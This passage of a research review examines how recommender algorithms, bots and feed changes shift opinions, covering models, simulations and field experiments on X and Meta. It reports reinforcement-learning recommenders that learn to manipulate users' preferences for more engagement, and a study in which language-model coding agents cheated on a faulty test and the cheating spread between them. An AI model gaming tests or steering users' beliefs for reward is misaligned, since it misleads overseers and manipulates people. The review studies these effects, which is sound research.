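A platform can also steer opinions by changing how often people hear one another. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* (Gezha and Kozitsin, 2026) models people in groups with more links inside them than between them. When two people are about to interact, the ranking algorithm allows the contact with a probability that depends on their opinions and groups.

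The model also needs the probability that a contact changes someone's mind. For two opposing opinions, Gezha and Kozitsin give figures from an online social network:

| Person's opinion | Chance of switching after contact with the same opinion | Chance of switching after contact with the other opinion |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Second | 4.9% | 6.6% |

People who had contact with the other side were only about 2 percentage points more likely to switch. People also switched after meeting someone who agreed with them, so much of the switching may have little to do with persuasion.

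Gezha and Kozitsin simulated 5,000 accounts, each holding one of two extreme opinions or a neutral one. Of these accounts, 500 were bots that promoted one extreme opinion to members of a group that mostly held the other. The simulation compared an unranked feed with one that favoured contact within groups and one that favoured contact between opposing opinions. The share of neutral people started at 20% and rose least, to 38%, with the unranked feed. Personalisation therefore does not always polarise people more than an unfiltered feed, at least when it also limits contact with bots. But the bots made up 10% of the accounts and were the most active members, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a single bot.

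Gezha and Kozitsin then let a platform owner adjust the probabilities over time to minimise the share of people with unwanted opinions. They prove that a best policy exists. When there are two opinions, that policy is the same regardless of how many groups there are or how the bots behave.

This is probably because the owner can only lose from contact when a person already holds the favoured opinion, and can only gain when the person holds the other one. The owner should therefore shield people who hold the favoured opinion from contact as far as the rules allow, and expose the others to as much contact as possible. The bots don't change this policy, but they can affect how well it works.

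This model assumes an owner who deliberately controls what users see and knows what everyone thinks and how likely each contact is to change their mind. It shows how much that control could achieve under those conditions, but we can't infer from it what a recommender that only optimizes for engagement will do.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward over time. If the reward is long-run engagement, the program may get the most reward by changing what people want.

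The model of Rossi and colleagues can illustrate this. Suppose Carla's opinion starts at 0.33, with weights of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, but early bad luck has led the feed to show her only articles against the closure. Her opinion has settled at -0.11, and she clicks on 56% of these articles. If the feed switches to articles for the closure, her chances of clicking on the next four are 44%, 54%, 61% and 66%. The feed gets fewer clicks at first, but after the fourth article its expected total is higher than if it had not switched. In the long run, Carla's opinion reaches 0.55 and her click rate 78%.

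A program that optimizes only for the next click would leave Carla's feed alone, while one that plans several steps ahead would switch it. The second program doesn't need a goal about opinions, because changing Carla's opinion is a means of getting more clicks.

This incentive exists only if users' opinions respond to what they see and some opinions lead to more engagement than others. In the model of Lanzetti and colleagues, the reward depends only on the distance between the item and the user's opinion. A planner that could offer every stance would therefore maximize its reward by showing people exactly what they already think, and it would gain nothing by changing their opinions.

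Designers may create this incentive without intending to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning programs that change the users whose behaviour they are supposed to predict. In a toy model of content recommendation, programs selected by an outer training process performed better by changing their users. Copies that happen to make their users easier to predict score well, so the outer process keeps them. This can happen even if each copy trains only on immediate results. The researchers reduced the problem by regularly moving programs between groups of users, so that a program did not benefit from the changes it had caused.

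Evans and Kasirzadeh call the deliberate version "user tampering". In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, they simulated a recommender of political content that used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users then responded more reliably to content for their side. The researchers had built the simulated users so that recommendations could polarise them, so the experiment is good evidence that such an algorithm will find and use this weakness if it exists, but it doesn't measure how many real people have it.

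Adding penalties to the recommender's goal might prevent this. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) examines when such penalties are strong enough. The paper's recommender plans over an unlimited future for a network of users with opinions on several connected topics. Its goal rewards engagement, measured as the user's opinion multiplied by the recommended stance. The goal also penalises extreme opinions, movement away from where opinions would settle without recommendations, strong recommendations, differences between neighbours' feeds, and recommendations far from the user's current opinion.

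If the weights are the same for all users and topics, and neighbours' feeds carry no penalty, the condition for a well-behaved problem is

$$q + c > \frac{(e + 2c)^2}{4\,(r + c)}$$

Here $e$ is the weight on engagement, $q$ is the combined weight on extreme opinions and on movement from the baseline, $r$ is the weight on strong recommendations, and $c$ is the weight on mismatch between the recommendation and the user's opinion. If $q$, $r$ and $c$ all equal 1, $e$ must stay below 2. When the weights differ between users, Mariano and Frasca's general condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary.

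When the condition fails, several things can go wrong, and Mariano and Frasca construct an example of each:

- An optimal policy exists, but under it opinions on one topic grow without limit.
- There is a limit to how low the cost can go, but no policy reaches it. In their example, a policy can always do a little better by letting an opinion fade more slowly.
- The cost ignores some directions in which opinions can grow, so the optimal policy does nothing to stop them.
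- In a network of ten users, the recommender can correct for people's underlying beliefs, but the group's average opinion on one topic still runs away even as the differences between its members shrink.
- No constant correction for those beliefs exists, so the usual way of constructing the policy fails.

In the third example, the optimal feed shows users a fixed multiple of their current opinion. Mariano and Frasca describe this input as zero, but it is zero only after a change of variables. With a multiple of 3, which their conditions allow, someone at 0.2 sees content at 0.6. As the person's opinion moves towards the content, the content moves further away.

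Opinions in this model have no upper limit, and engagement grows in proportion to them. On a scale with fixed ends, opinions would presumably stop at one end, which is less dramatic but still bad. The cases in which opinions grow without limit, like the results of Rossi and colleagues, depend heavily on the assumption that extreme users are more engaging. Mariano and Frasca suggest using their condition as a limit when choosing weights, though a real company would first have to estimate how its users respond.

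Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) attempted that estimate in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had yet deployed. They then defined a range of changes they considered safe, such as those that would occur without the recommender's interference, and penalised the recommender for causing changes outside it. In simulations, the penalised recommender avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. But someone has to decide which changes are safe, and if the past data come from a feed that had already changed its users, it is hard to estimate how their preferences would have developed without it.

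The planner can also be outside the platform, since it doesn't need to control the feed if it can learn how the feed responds to its accounts. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*, a study by Chen, Dai and colleagues first posted in 2024, models a group in which a recommender influences who hears whom. It then uses reinforcement learning to plan the actions of accounts that try to spread an opinion through the group.

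## Experiments that placed automated accounts or signals among people

The 2022 simulation predicts that one bot can shift nearly everybody in a group, including people who rarely or never react to its posts. To test this on people, researchers would have to run many separate groups, put a bot in some of them, and compare the members who never came across the bot with members of the groups without one. Several experiments have come close to this design, but they usually lack some part of it. Most have also measured what people do, such as voting, replying or downloading a song, rather than what they believe.

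### People outside the bot's reach

An experiment around the 2024 US presidential election showed the clearest effect on beliefs. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) put 1,265 people into live online sessions of 10 to 28 people. Each participant rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and explained their rating. One false statement was that electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30% of the cars on US roads. Participants then saw three other answers and could change their rating.

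In the control group, all three answers came from other participants. In the treatment group, two came from participants and one from a bot built on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The team had told the bot whether the statement was true, and the bot argued for the correct answer using material from news articles, in a style meant to suit each reader. Participants then chose three of six accounts to follow and repeated the procedure with two more statements on the same topic.

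Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on average with the bot and by 0.10 points without it. The difference of 0.25 is about 6% of the length of the scale, or half a standard deviation of the individual shifts. (The paper's main table of these shifts has the labels of the two groups swapped, but the supplementary tables agree with the text.)

Every participant in the treatment group had their own bot, so a bot could influence each of them directly. Participants had little chance to pass on a bot's arguments to each other. As Proma and colleagues describe the procedure, peers wrote the answers that participants saw before any bot replied, and the next round brought a new statement. The 0.25-point effect therefore seems to be almost entirely direct influence, although the team says it cannot isolate which account changed a participant's mind.

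They also conclude that the bot changed which other people participants followed. In the treatment group, 70% followed the bot at least once, and participants also seemed to choose more accurate people. To measure this, the team scored each of the three accounts a participant followed from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), dropped the most accurate, and averaged the other two. The average was 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group.

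This comparison favours the treatment group, because the score leaves out the bot when a participant follows it and two people, but leaves out the most accurate person when a control participant follows three people. If everyone followed accounts at random and people's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 4, the average would be 2.0 for someone who followed the bot and two people, and 2.6 for someone who followed three people. Participants followed the bot in roughly half of the rounds, so the scoring alone could produce a gap of about 0.3, compared with the 0.46 that the team found. The exact size depends on how people choose whom to follow. Separately, the team found that control participants followed the most accurate person about as often as treatment participants followed the bot, which suggests that both groups were looking for accurate accounts anyway.

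An experiment on Reddit measured the activity, but not the opinions, of people who had no contact with the automated account. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) selected 2,442 recent posts and comments in 12 forums on uncontroversial subjects, such as books and household tips, and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. In eight of these, the user who wrote the post or comment received a small award with a message from an account that either introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop" or posed as a person. The same software ran both. The message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Users in the ninth condition received nothing.

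The awards did not make people more active over the next 12 hours. Recipients of the bot's lottery awards made fewer contributions than the control group (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (p = 0.009), so these awards may have discouraged them.

The team then looked at how other users voted on and replied to the recipients' later contributions. These contributions were separate from the post with the award, and only the recipient could see who had sent the award and why, so any effect on other users would have come through the recipient. Awards from the bot had no detectable effect on these votes or replies. The only difference from the control group was that recipients of moral praise from the supposed human received more votes afterwards (p = 0.048).

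Eight kinds of award and three measures make 24 comparisons with the control group. About one of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and one did. Oda and colleagues also note that the effect disappears under stricter tests. However, each condition had only about 270 people, and activity on Reddit is so uneven that the study could have missed a small effect. A badge worth a dollar is also a weak stimulus compared with an account that argues for a position every day.

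A cruder bot drew much more attention on aNobii, a social network for book lovers. *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) describes an account with an empty profile that the researchers used to collect data from the site. The account visited every profile it could reach about twice a month and did nothing else. In July 2010 the site began letting users see who had visited their pages. By December 2011 the account ranked second on the site for the number of different people who had written on its page, behind a well-known writer.

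The team then used this fame. In one night, the bot sent out about 3,000 messages, each suggesting that the recipient add a particular user as a contact. Of the 361 users who added anybody in the next 36 hours, 52% added the person the bot had suggested. This is the figure that the team stresses, but it leaves out everyone who added nobody. About 190 successes out of 3,000 suggestions is a rate of 6%. (The site's administrators suspended the account soon afterwards and deleted the messages, so some recipients may never have seen them.)

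Even the 6% is partly coincidence, because many of the suggestions came from an algorithm trained to predict which contacts people would add anyway. The team reports no comparison with similar users who got no suggestion. Random suggestions are better evidence, because people would seldom have added those users unprompted. These suggestions made up 11% of the successes, or around 20 new contacts.

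Some of the bot's effects spread between users. They discussed it on one another's pages, and a few set up empty profiles to imitate it. Although the bot expressed no opinions, two opposing groups formed after the suggestions went out, one with 102 members who defended the bot and one with 72 who objected to it. The split largely followed existing friendships. About 74% of the social links among these people were within their own group, compared with 52% when the team rewired the links at random.

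No one can say how many users took sides because of their friends. The bot had visited almost everyone it could reach, so nearly all of these users had also had contact with it, and there was no version of aNobii without the bot for comparison.

### Votes in a rearranged network

In the laboratory, researchers can create many copies of a group and change one thing about it. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), did this with 2,520 people who played a voting game. Each game had 24 players in two parties of 12, yellow and purple. Players could change their vote as often as they liked for four minutes. At the end, each player earned 2 if their own party had more than 60% of the vote, 0.5 if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. Players therefore had a reason to hold out for their own party, but also to give in if they would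 otherwise earn nothing.

During the game, each player saw a running poll of six other players. Every player also appeared in six polls, so all players had equal reach. But one party's reach could still be distributed more effectively than the other's. Suppose all 12 yellow players see four yellows and two purples. Six of the purple players also see four yellows and two purples, while the other six see only purples. Yellow leads in 18 of the 24 polls, because half of purple's appearances are in the polls of six people who already agree with it.

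Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party wastes its votes. They measure it with a score for each player:

$$a_i = \begin{cases} \Delta_i & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge 1/2 \\ -(1-\Delta_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the share of player $i$'s poll that belongs to $i$'s own party. In the example, every yellow player scores 0.67. Six purple players score -0.67 and six score 1, so purple averages 0.17. The gap between the parties is 0.5, the same as in the gerrymandered games that people played.

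| Who sees whom | Average vote share | Games that reached a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% | 55% |
| Polls that favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side | 51% | 15% |
| Bots placed evenly for both parties | 50% | 0% |

The vote share is for the favoured party, or for the yellow party where neither was favoured. Rearranging the polls gave the favoured party 57% of the vote on average, without bots or false messages. This is useful evidence for the last step in model-mediated influence, in which a change in whom people hear changes what the group decides. The experiment does not cover the earlier steps, because the researchers designed the networks themselves. The players were also randomly assigned to parties and voting for money, and they may not have held any opinion.

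The bots helped their party less than the rearranged polls did. They always voted for it, and its average vote share rose to 53% (p = 0.002), but it did not win significantly more often than its opponent (p = 0.2). In a game with 24 votes, a 53% share is less than one vote above an even split. The bots were among the 24 players, so the share probably includes their votes. A person in a bot's place would sometimes have switched sides, and one switch per game would lower the party's share by about 4 percentage points. The people in these games may therefore have voted much as they would have without the bots.

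Most human players could also see a bot. If each of the six bots appeared in six polls, as the equal-reach rule requires, they filled 36 places, enough for two in every human player's poll. Stewart and colleagues report results only for whole games, so we can't tell what happened to any players who saw no bots.

The bots had their largest effect on whether a game reached a decision. Only 18% of games did with bots on one side, and none did with bots on both. This is partly because, if the bots' votes count, the party without bots needed 15 of the 18 people to pass 60%. But the party with bots needed only nine, and it rarely won either. The deadlock with bots on both sides matches the voter-model result for opposing zealots.

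### False signals that later users see

A bot can affect a group just by liking a comment, because everyone who arrives later sees the higher count. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of a single vote on a news site where users vote comments up or down, and which they could not name for legal reasons. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Each comment was randomly given one false up-vote, one false down-vote or, for comparison, no false vote.

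The false up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Users mostly corrected the false down-votes. The size of the effect depended on the topic and on whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral adds that the positive bias persisted over the five months.

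Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding to a mixture of higher turnout and changed opinion. The false votes increased the number of people who voted, and because users of the site tend to vote up, higher turnout can raise a comment's score even if nobody likes the comment any better. For example, a comment that normally gets eight up-votes and two down-votes has a score of 6. If 15 people vote in the same proportions, the score is 9.

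Later readers had no contact with whoever cast the false vote. They saw a total that combined it with votes from people who had reacted to earlier totals. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning where a rating ends up depends on how it started. The experiment is strong evidence that people pass on the effect of an artificial signal through a shared score. But the false vote remained in the total, so we can't tell how much later readers were reacting to that vote and how much to the real votes it had attracted.

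Path dependence is easier to see when researchers can run the same process more than once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs and download them. Some participants saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

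All eight worlds began with the same songs and download counts of zero, so they should have ended with much the same hits if quality alone decided success. When the researchers made the counts more prominent, the gap between hits and flops grew and hits became harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly, but for most others a few early downloads could matter a great deal. The researchers planted no false signals, but the experiment shows why one can work, since chance differences at the start were enough to produce different hits in identical markets.

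In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the song popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs, however, gradually recovered from the bottom of the false ranking because enough people listened to them and liked them.

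In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt explains how such a recovery can happen. Some people resist the crowd and choose what they think is best. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, so the better option can start with a small minority and become the most popular.

Suppose a chart falsely shows that the better of two songs has 10% of the downloads. In each new group of listeners, 40% choose the better song independently, and the other 60% split in proportion to the chart. The better song then gets 40% plus 60% of 10%, or 46%. If the chart is updated after each group to show that group's choices, the better song's share rises to 68% in the next group and 81% in the one after. But if the 60% always choose whichever song is leading, the better song stays at 40%. Whether the same share of independent listeners can correct a false chart therefore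 depends on how the others respond to it.

Political opinions may not correct themselves in the same way. Independent listeners could correct the chart because they largely agreed on which songs were good, but on a disputed question they may push the result in both directions. The false signals in these experiments also came only at the start, whereas a bot can keep adding votes for as long as it runs, so people have to keep correcting new errors.

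### Groups of artificial agents

Software agents are easier to study than people because a researcher can record everything each agent sees and does. Such studies can show how a behaviour spreads from one agent to another, but they are not evidence about human beliefs.

In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 agents that gossip about one another's honesty. The agents follow equations and are not language models. In each conversation, one agent tells one or more others how honest it thinks some agent is, and the listeners use Bayes' rule to update their opinions of both the speaker and the agent being discussed. One agent, the manipulator, always lies and tries to convince everyone that it is honest. Ordinary agents pass on what they have heard, so the manipulator's false reputation can reach agents it has never spoken to.

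The result depends on how agents choose what to talk about. In one version they prefer familiar subjects:

$$P(a \text{ talks about } c) \propto \text{Acq}_{ac}^{\,S}$$

$\text{Acq}_{ac}$ counts how often $a$ has heard from or about $c$, and $S$ is about 3.16 for ordinary agents. An agent twice as familiar as another is about nine times as likely to come up. Under this rule, a well-placed manipulator can spread its propaganda effectively because every mention makes the next one more likely. When agents instead picked topics at random, the manipulator's influence collapsed in every type of network the team tried, and opinions became stable and broadly accurate.

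Kainz and colleagues recommend that people diversify the topics they follow. In the model, this helps partly because the manipulator gets less attention. When the subject of a conversation is chosen at random from 50 agents, only about 2% of conversations are about the manipulator. A recommender that shows people more of what they have already engaged with works more like the first version, but the simulation doesn't include one. It also covers only one kind of lie, about the liar's own honesty.

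*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is closer to a direct test of indirect spread, with language models as the subjects. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. Vaid told them not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

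Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 others always submitted honest code, and the remaining 191 were free to choose. On the first problem, 11% of these 191 cheated in the round after the planted agent first cheated, and 30% did so three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

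Only six agents in each network were the planted agent's neighbours, so most of the cheaters had never seen its code. Many of them can't have learned to cheat from it even indirectly. Six agents are about 3% of 191, so at least 8 of the first 11 percentage points of cheating must have had another cause. Vaid found a likely cause in a separate experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The planted honest agents may therefore have caused some of the cheating.

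Every network contained a planted cheater, so there is no paired run without one to show how much cheating would have occurred anyway. Copying also may not explain all of the gap between 44% and 2%. If some problems are easier to cheat on than others, agents working on those problems will cheat more and have more cheating neighbours, even if no agent copies another.

Vaid's experiments with planted records avoid this difficulty because they changed only what an agent saw. When the record included one cheat that the system had accepted, GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. These experiments show that the record directly influences some models, so copying probably caused much of the growth in the networks. All the agents in the networks ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, which copied readily. A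 network of agents that don't copy would presumably have stopped the spread at once.

Warnings also slowed the spread of cheating. When the honest agents told their neighbours that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. All 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on the second problem.

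## Field experiments that changed people's feeds

A recommender reaches every user of a platform, so it could affect opinions much more than any bot could. Researchers can measure this effect by giving randomly chosen users a different feed and surveying everyone afterwards. Some of these studies record only what people see, while others record how they feel or what they think.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

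In 2023, users of X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, which they report in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*.

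The polling firm YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its US panel, and the team accepted only people who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey. The team randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, with equal probability, and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 completed a second survey.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments. One switched the algorithm on for some of the 1,206 people who had it off, and the other switched it off for some of the 3,759 who had it on. In both, the comparison group kept its existing feed.

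About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. A browser extension recorded the actual setting for a smaller group, 89% of whom were on their assigned feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by assignment, whether or not they complied, so the estimated effects are slightly smaller than the effects on people who complied. Participants who were assigned to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than the others (22.7% against 20.9%), but the team's checks suggest that this does not explain the results.

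| Outcome at the end | Chronological throughout | Switched to the algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

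Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals are wide, so the true effects could be very small or about twice the estimates. The figure for priorities comes from averaging individual scores of 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so it does not mean that 4.7% of people changed sides.

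With this many outcomes, a few could look significant by chance, so the team combined all the questions about policy and current news into a single index. The index rose by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21, p = 0.004).

The algorithm changed opinions on current issues but did not detectably change party identification or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The combined estimated effect on the two was -0.004 standard deviations.

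Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. A small sample probably doesn't explain this, because this half of the study had three times as many people as the other half. The index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.045 (calculated from the published p-value). If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by 0.12, and the study would almost certainly have detected it.

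In the table, the people who switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had used it all along, as expected if the long-time users had already changed in the same way. But people had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

### How a feed can outlast its algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Suppose Carla turns on the algorithmic feed of her town's app, and it shows her posts by an unfamiliar campaigner against the street closure. She likes his posts and follows him. When she switches back to the chronological feed a month later, his posts still appear because she still follows him. The algorithm therefore continues to influence what she sees after she has turned it off.

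The data support most of these steps. The browser extension saved the first 100 posts that a participant would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and a much smaller share from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%).

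Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account at the end (0.5 to 7.0). The increase in following activist accounts came entirely from conservative activists, and the team found no significant change in how many people followed liberal accounts.

The team then compared the chronological feeds that the two groups would have seen at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, an increase of 60%. The two groups' feeds did not differ in this way before the experiment. This is good evidence that ranking indirectly affects what people see later, although only 599 participants supplied feeds at the end, and probably only about a quarter of them had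 started on the chronological feed.

Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence for the last step comes from comparing different people. Long-time users of the algorithm kept following much the same accounts, and kept their opinions, when they switched it off. A direct test would move the people who had newly switched to the algorithm back to the chronological feed and survey them again months later. The explanation also seems to have come after the result, since the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) calls the asymmetry "very surprising at first".

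New follows probably don't explain the whole change in opinions, because the share of people following a conservative account rose by less than the opinion measures did. While the algorithm was on, participants also saw the posts it recommended, including some from accounts they never followed.

Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. They were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the team reweighted the groups to match on these characteristics, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits. Gauthier and colleagues mention autonomy and a desire for control. People who had avoided the algorithm may also have been less used to the kind of post it favours.

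It is also unclear which change in the feed mattered. The extra conservative content came to about 2.5 posts in every hundred, and the loss of news posts was six times as large. Both feeds still contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The experiment changed all of this at once, along with how much people used X, so it measures the effect of the whole algorithm, not just its political slant.

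The effects seem to have come from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm amplified whatever was engaging, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. In another country or period, the same kind of ranking might move people in a different direction.

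A bot that briefly changed a recommender's output could have a lasting effect in the same way, if people followed the accounts it helped promote. This is an inference, because the experiment tested the algorithm as a whole and not any account's influence on it.

### Meta's experiments in 2020

Three years earlier, academics working with Meta had found no such change in opinions on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election.

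The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that political content in the volunteers' Facebook feeds rose by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, while uncivil content fell by 43%. The volunteers also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, but the team found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

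*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a related experiment that left the algorithm on but made it show users less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and 23,377 people completed at least one survey after the election. The share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the rest of the replacement came from sources without a clear leaning.

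None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably. They covered affective polarisation, ideological extremity, and views on issues, candidates and the election. Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. People also partly offset the change to their feeds by engaging at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they did see.

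A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut the share of political news by more than half and reduced people's knowledge of the news, but it did not significantly affect polarisation or other political attitudes. In a study published in July 2026, the same collaboration removed sources that repeatedly post falsehoods. Most users had seldom seen such sources, and removing them did not measurably change users' beliefs, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

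Whether these null results rule out a small effect depends on how small it is. Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023) quotes Guess and colleagues as saying their findings "rule out even modest effects". Eckles had expected effects on attitudes of at most 0.02 standard deviations (*New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, 2023). With standard errors of 0.01 or more, the experiments would have missed many effects of that size.

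Even an effect of 0.02 standard deviations could matter on a large platform. It amounts to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, so if everyone's feed had that effect, more than two million people would change their answer. The Meta experiments are good evidence against large effects over three months, but not against effects this small.

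### Why X and Meta gave different answers

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Meta's chronological-feed experiment switched an algorithm off, and switching X's algorithm off had no detectable effect either. Affective polarisation did not change in either experiment. Some opinions on X did shift when the algorithm was switched on, but nobody tested that change on Facebook or Instagram.

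This makes prior exposure a plausible explanation. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced which pages people followed and what they thought, three months without it might not undo much. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot measure the effects of earlier use, and that removing like-minded content might reduce polarisation less than adding it would increase it. Their results did not differ by how long people had been on Facebook. This counts slightly against the explanation, but we can infer little from it about people who are entirely new to the platform.

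Gauthier and colleagues find some further support in studies where people left Facebook, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving in 2020 reduced Trump's self-reported net votes, though the estimate missed the study's preset significance threshold. These results do not isolate the effect of follows, because leaving a platform changes much more than whom people hear from.

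Differences between the platforms may matter too, because an algorithm that ranks mostly family news and hobbies has less opportunity to change anyone's politics. About half the posts in the X feeds were political, compared with 13.5% of what participants saw on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram. The studies defined political content differently, but the gap is large. The 15% rise in political content on Facebook added only about two political posts per hundred.

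The timing also differed. The Meta experiments took place around a presidential election, when many people had already made up their minds and were seeing political messages from many sources. The X experiment took place in the summer of 2023 and measured opinions on newer issues, such as the Trump investigations, and those opinions may have been easier to change.

According to University College Dublin, Meta also made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary algorithm during the election, starting around the beginning of November 2020, to make untrustworthy news less visible. Users saw at least 24% less misinformation, and in March 2021 the algorithm returned to how it had worked before. The comparison group therefore had a feed with less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment, so the findings may not apply to the algorithm that Facebook normally runs.

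The choice of outcomes may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Several of the measures Nyhan and colleagues used record how closely people's views match their own side's. If a feed moved everyone slightly to the right, conservatives would become more consistent and liberals less so, and the two changes could cancel out. Gauthier and colleagues measured the direction of opinions, so they could detect such a shift.

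Differences in platform and period cannot explain the asymmetry in the X experiment, because both halves ran on X during the same weeks. These differences could still explain why Facebook's algorithm might have had little influence to begin with. The Meta results fit either an algorithm that changed people's opinions years earlier or one that never changed them. To tell which is true, researchers would need to switch an algorithm on for people who had not used it before.

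All these experiments changed some individuals' feeds and left the rest of the platform unchanged. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that the friends of people with chronological feeds often still had algorithmic ones, which could influence what those friends posted. Comparing the treatment and control groups would not reveal any effect that reached both in this way.

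### Moving hostile posts up or down

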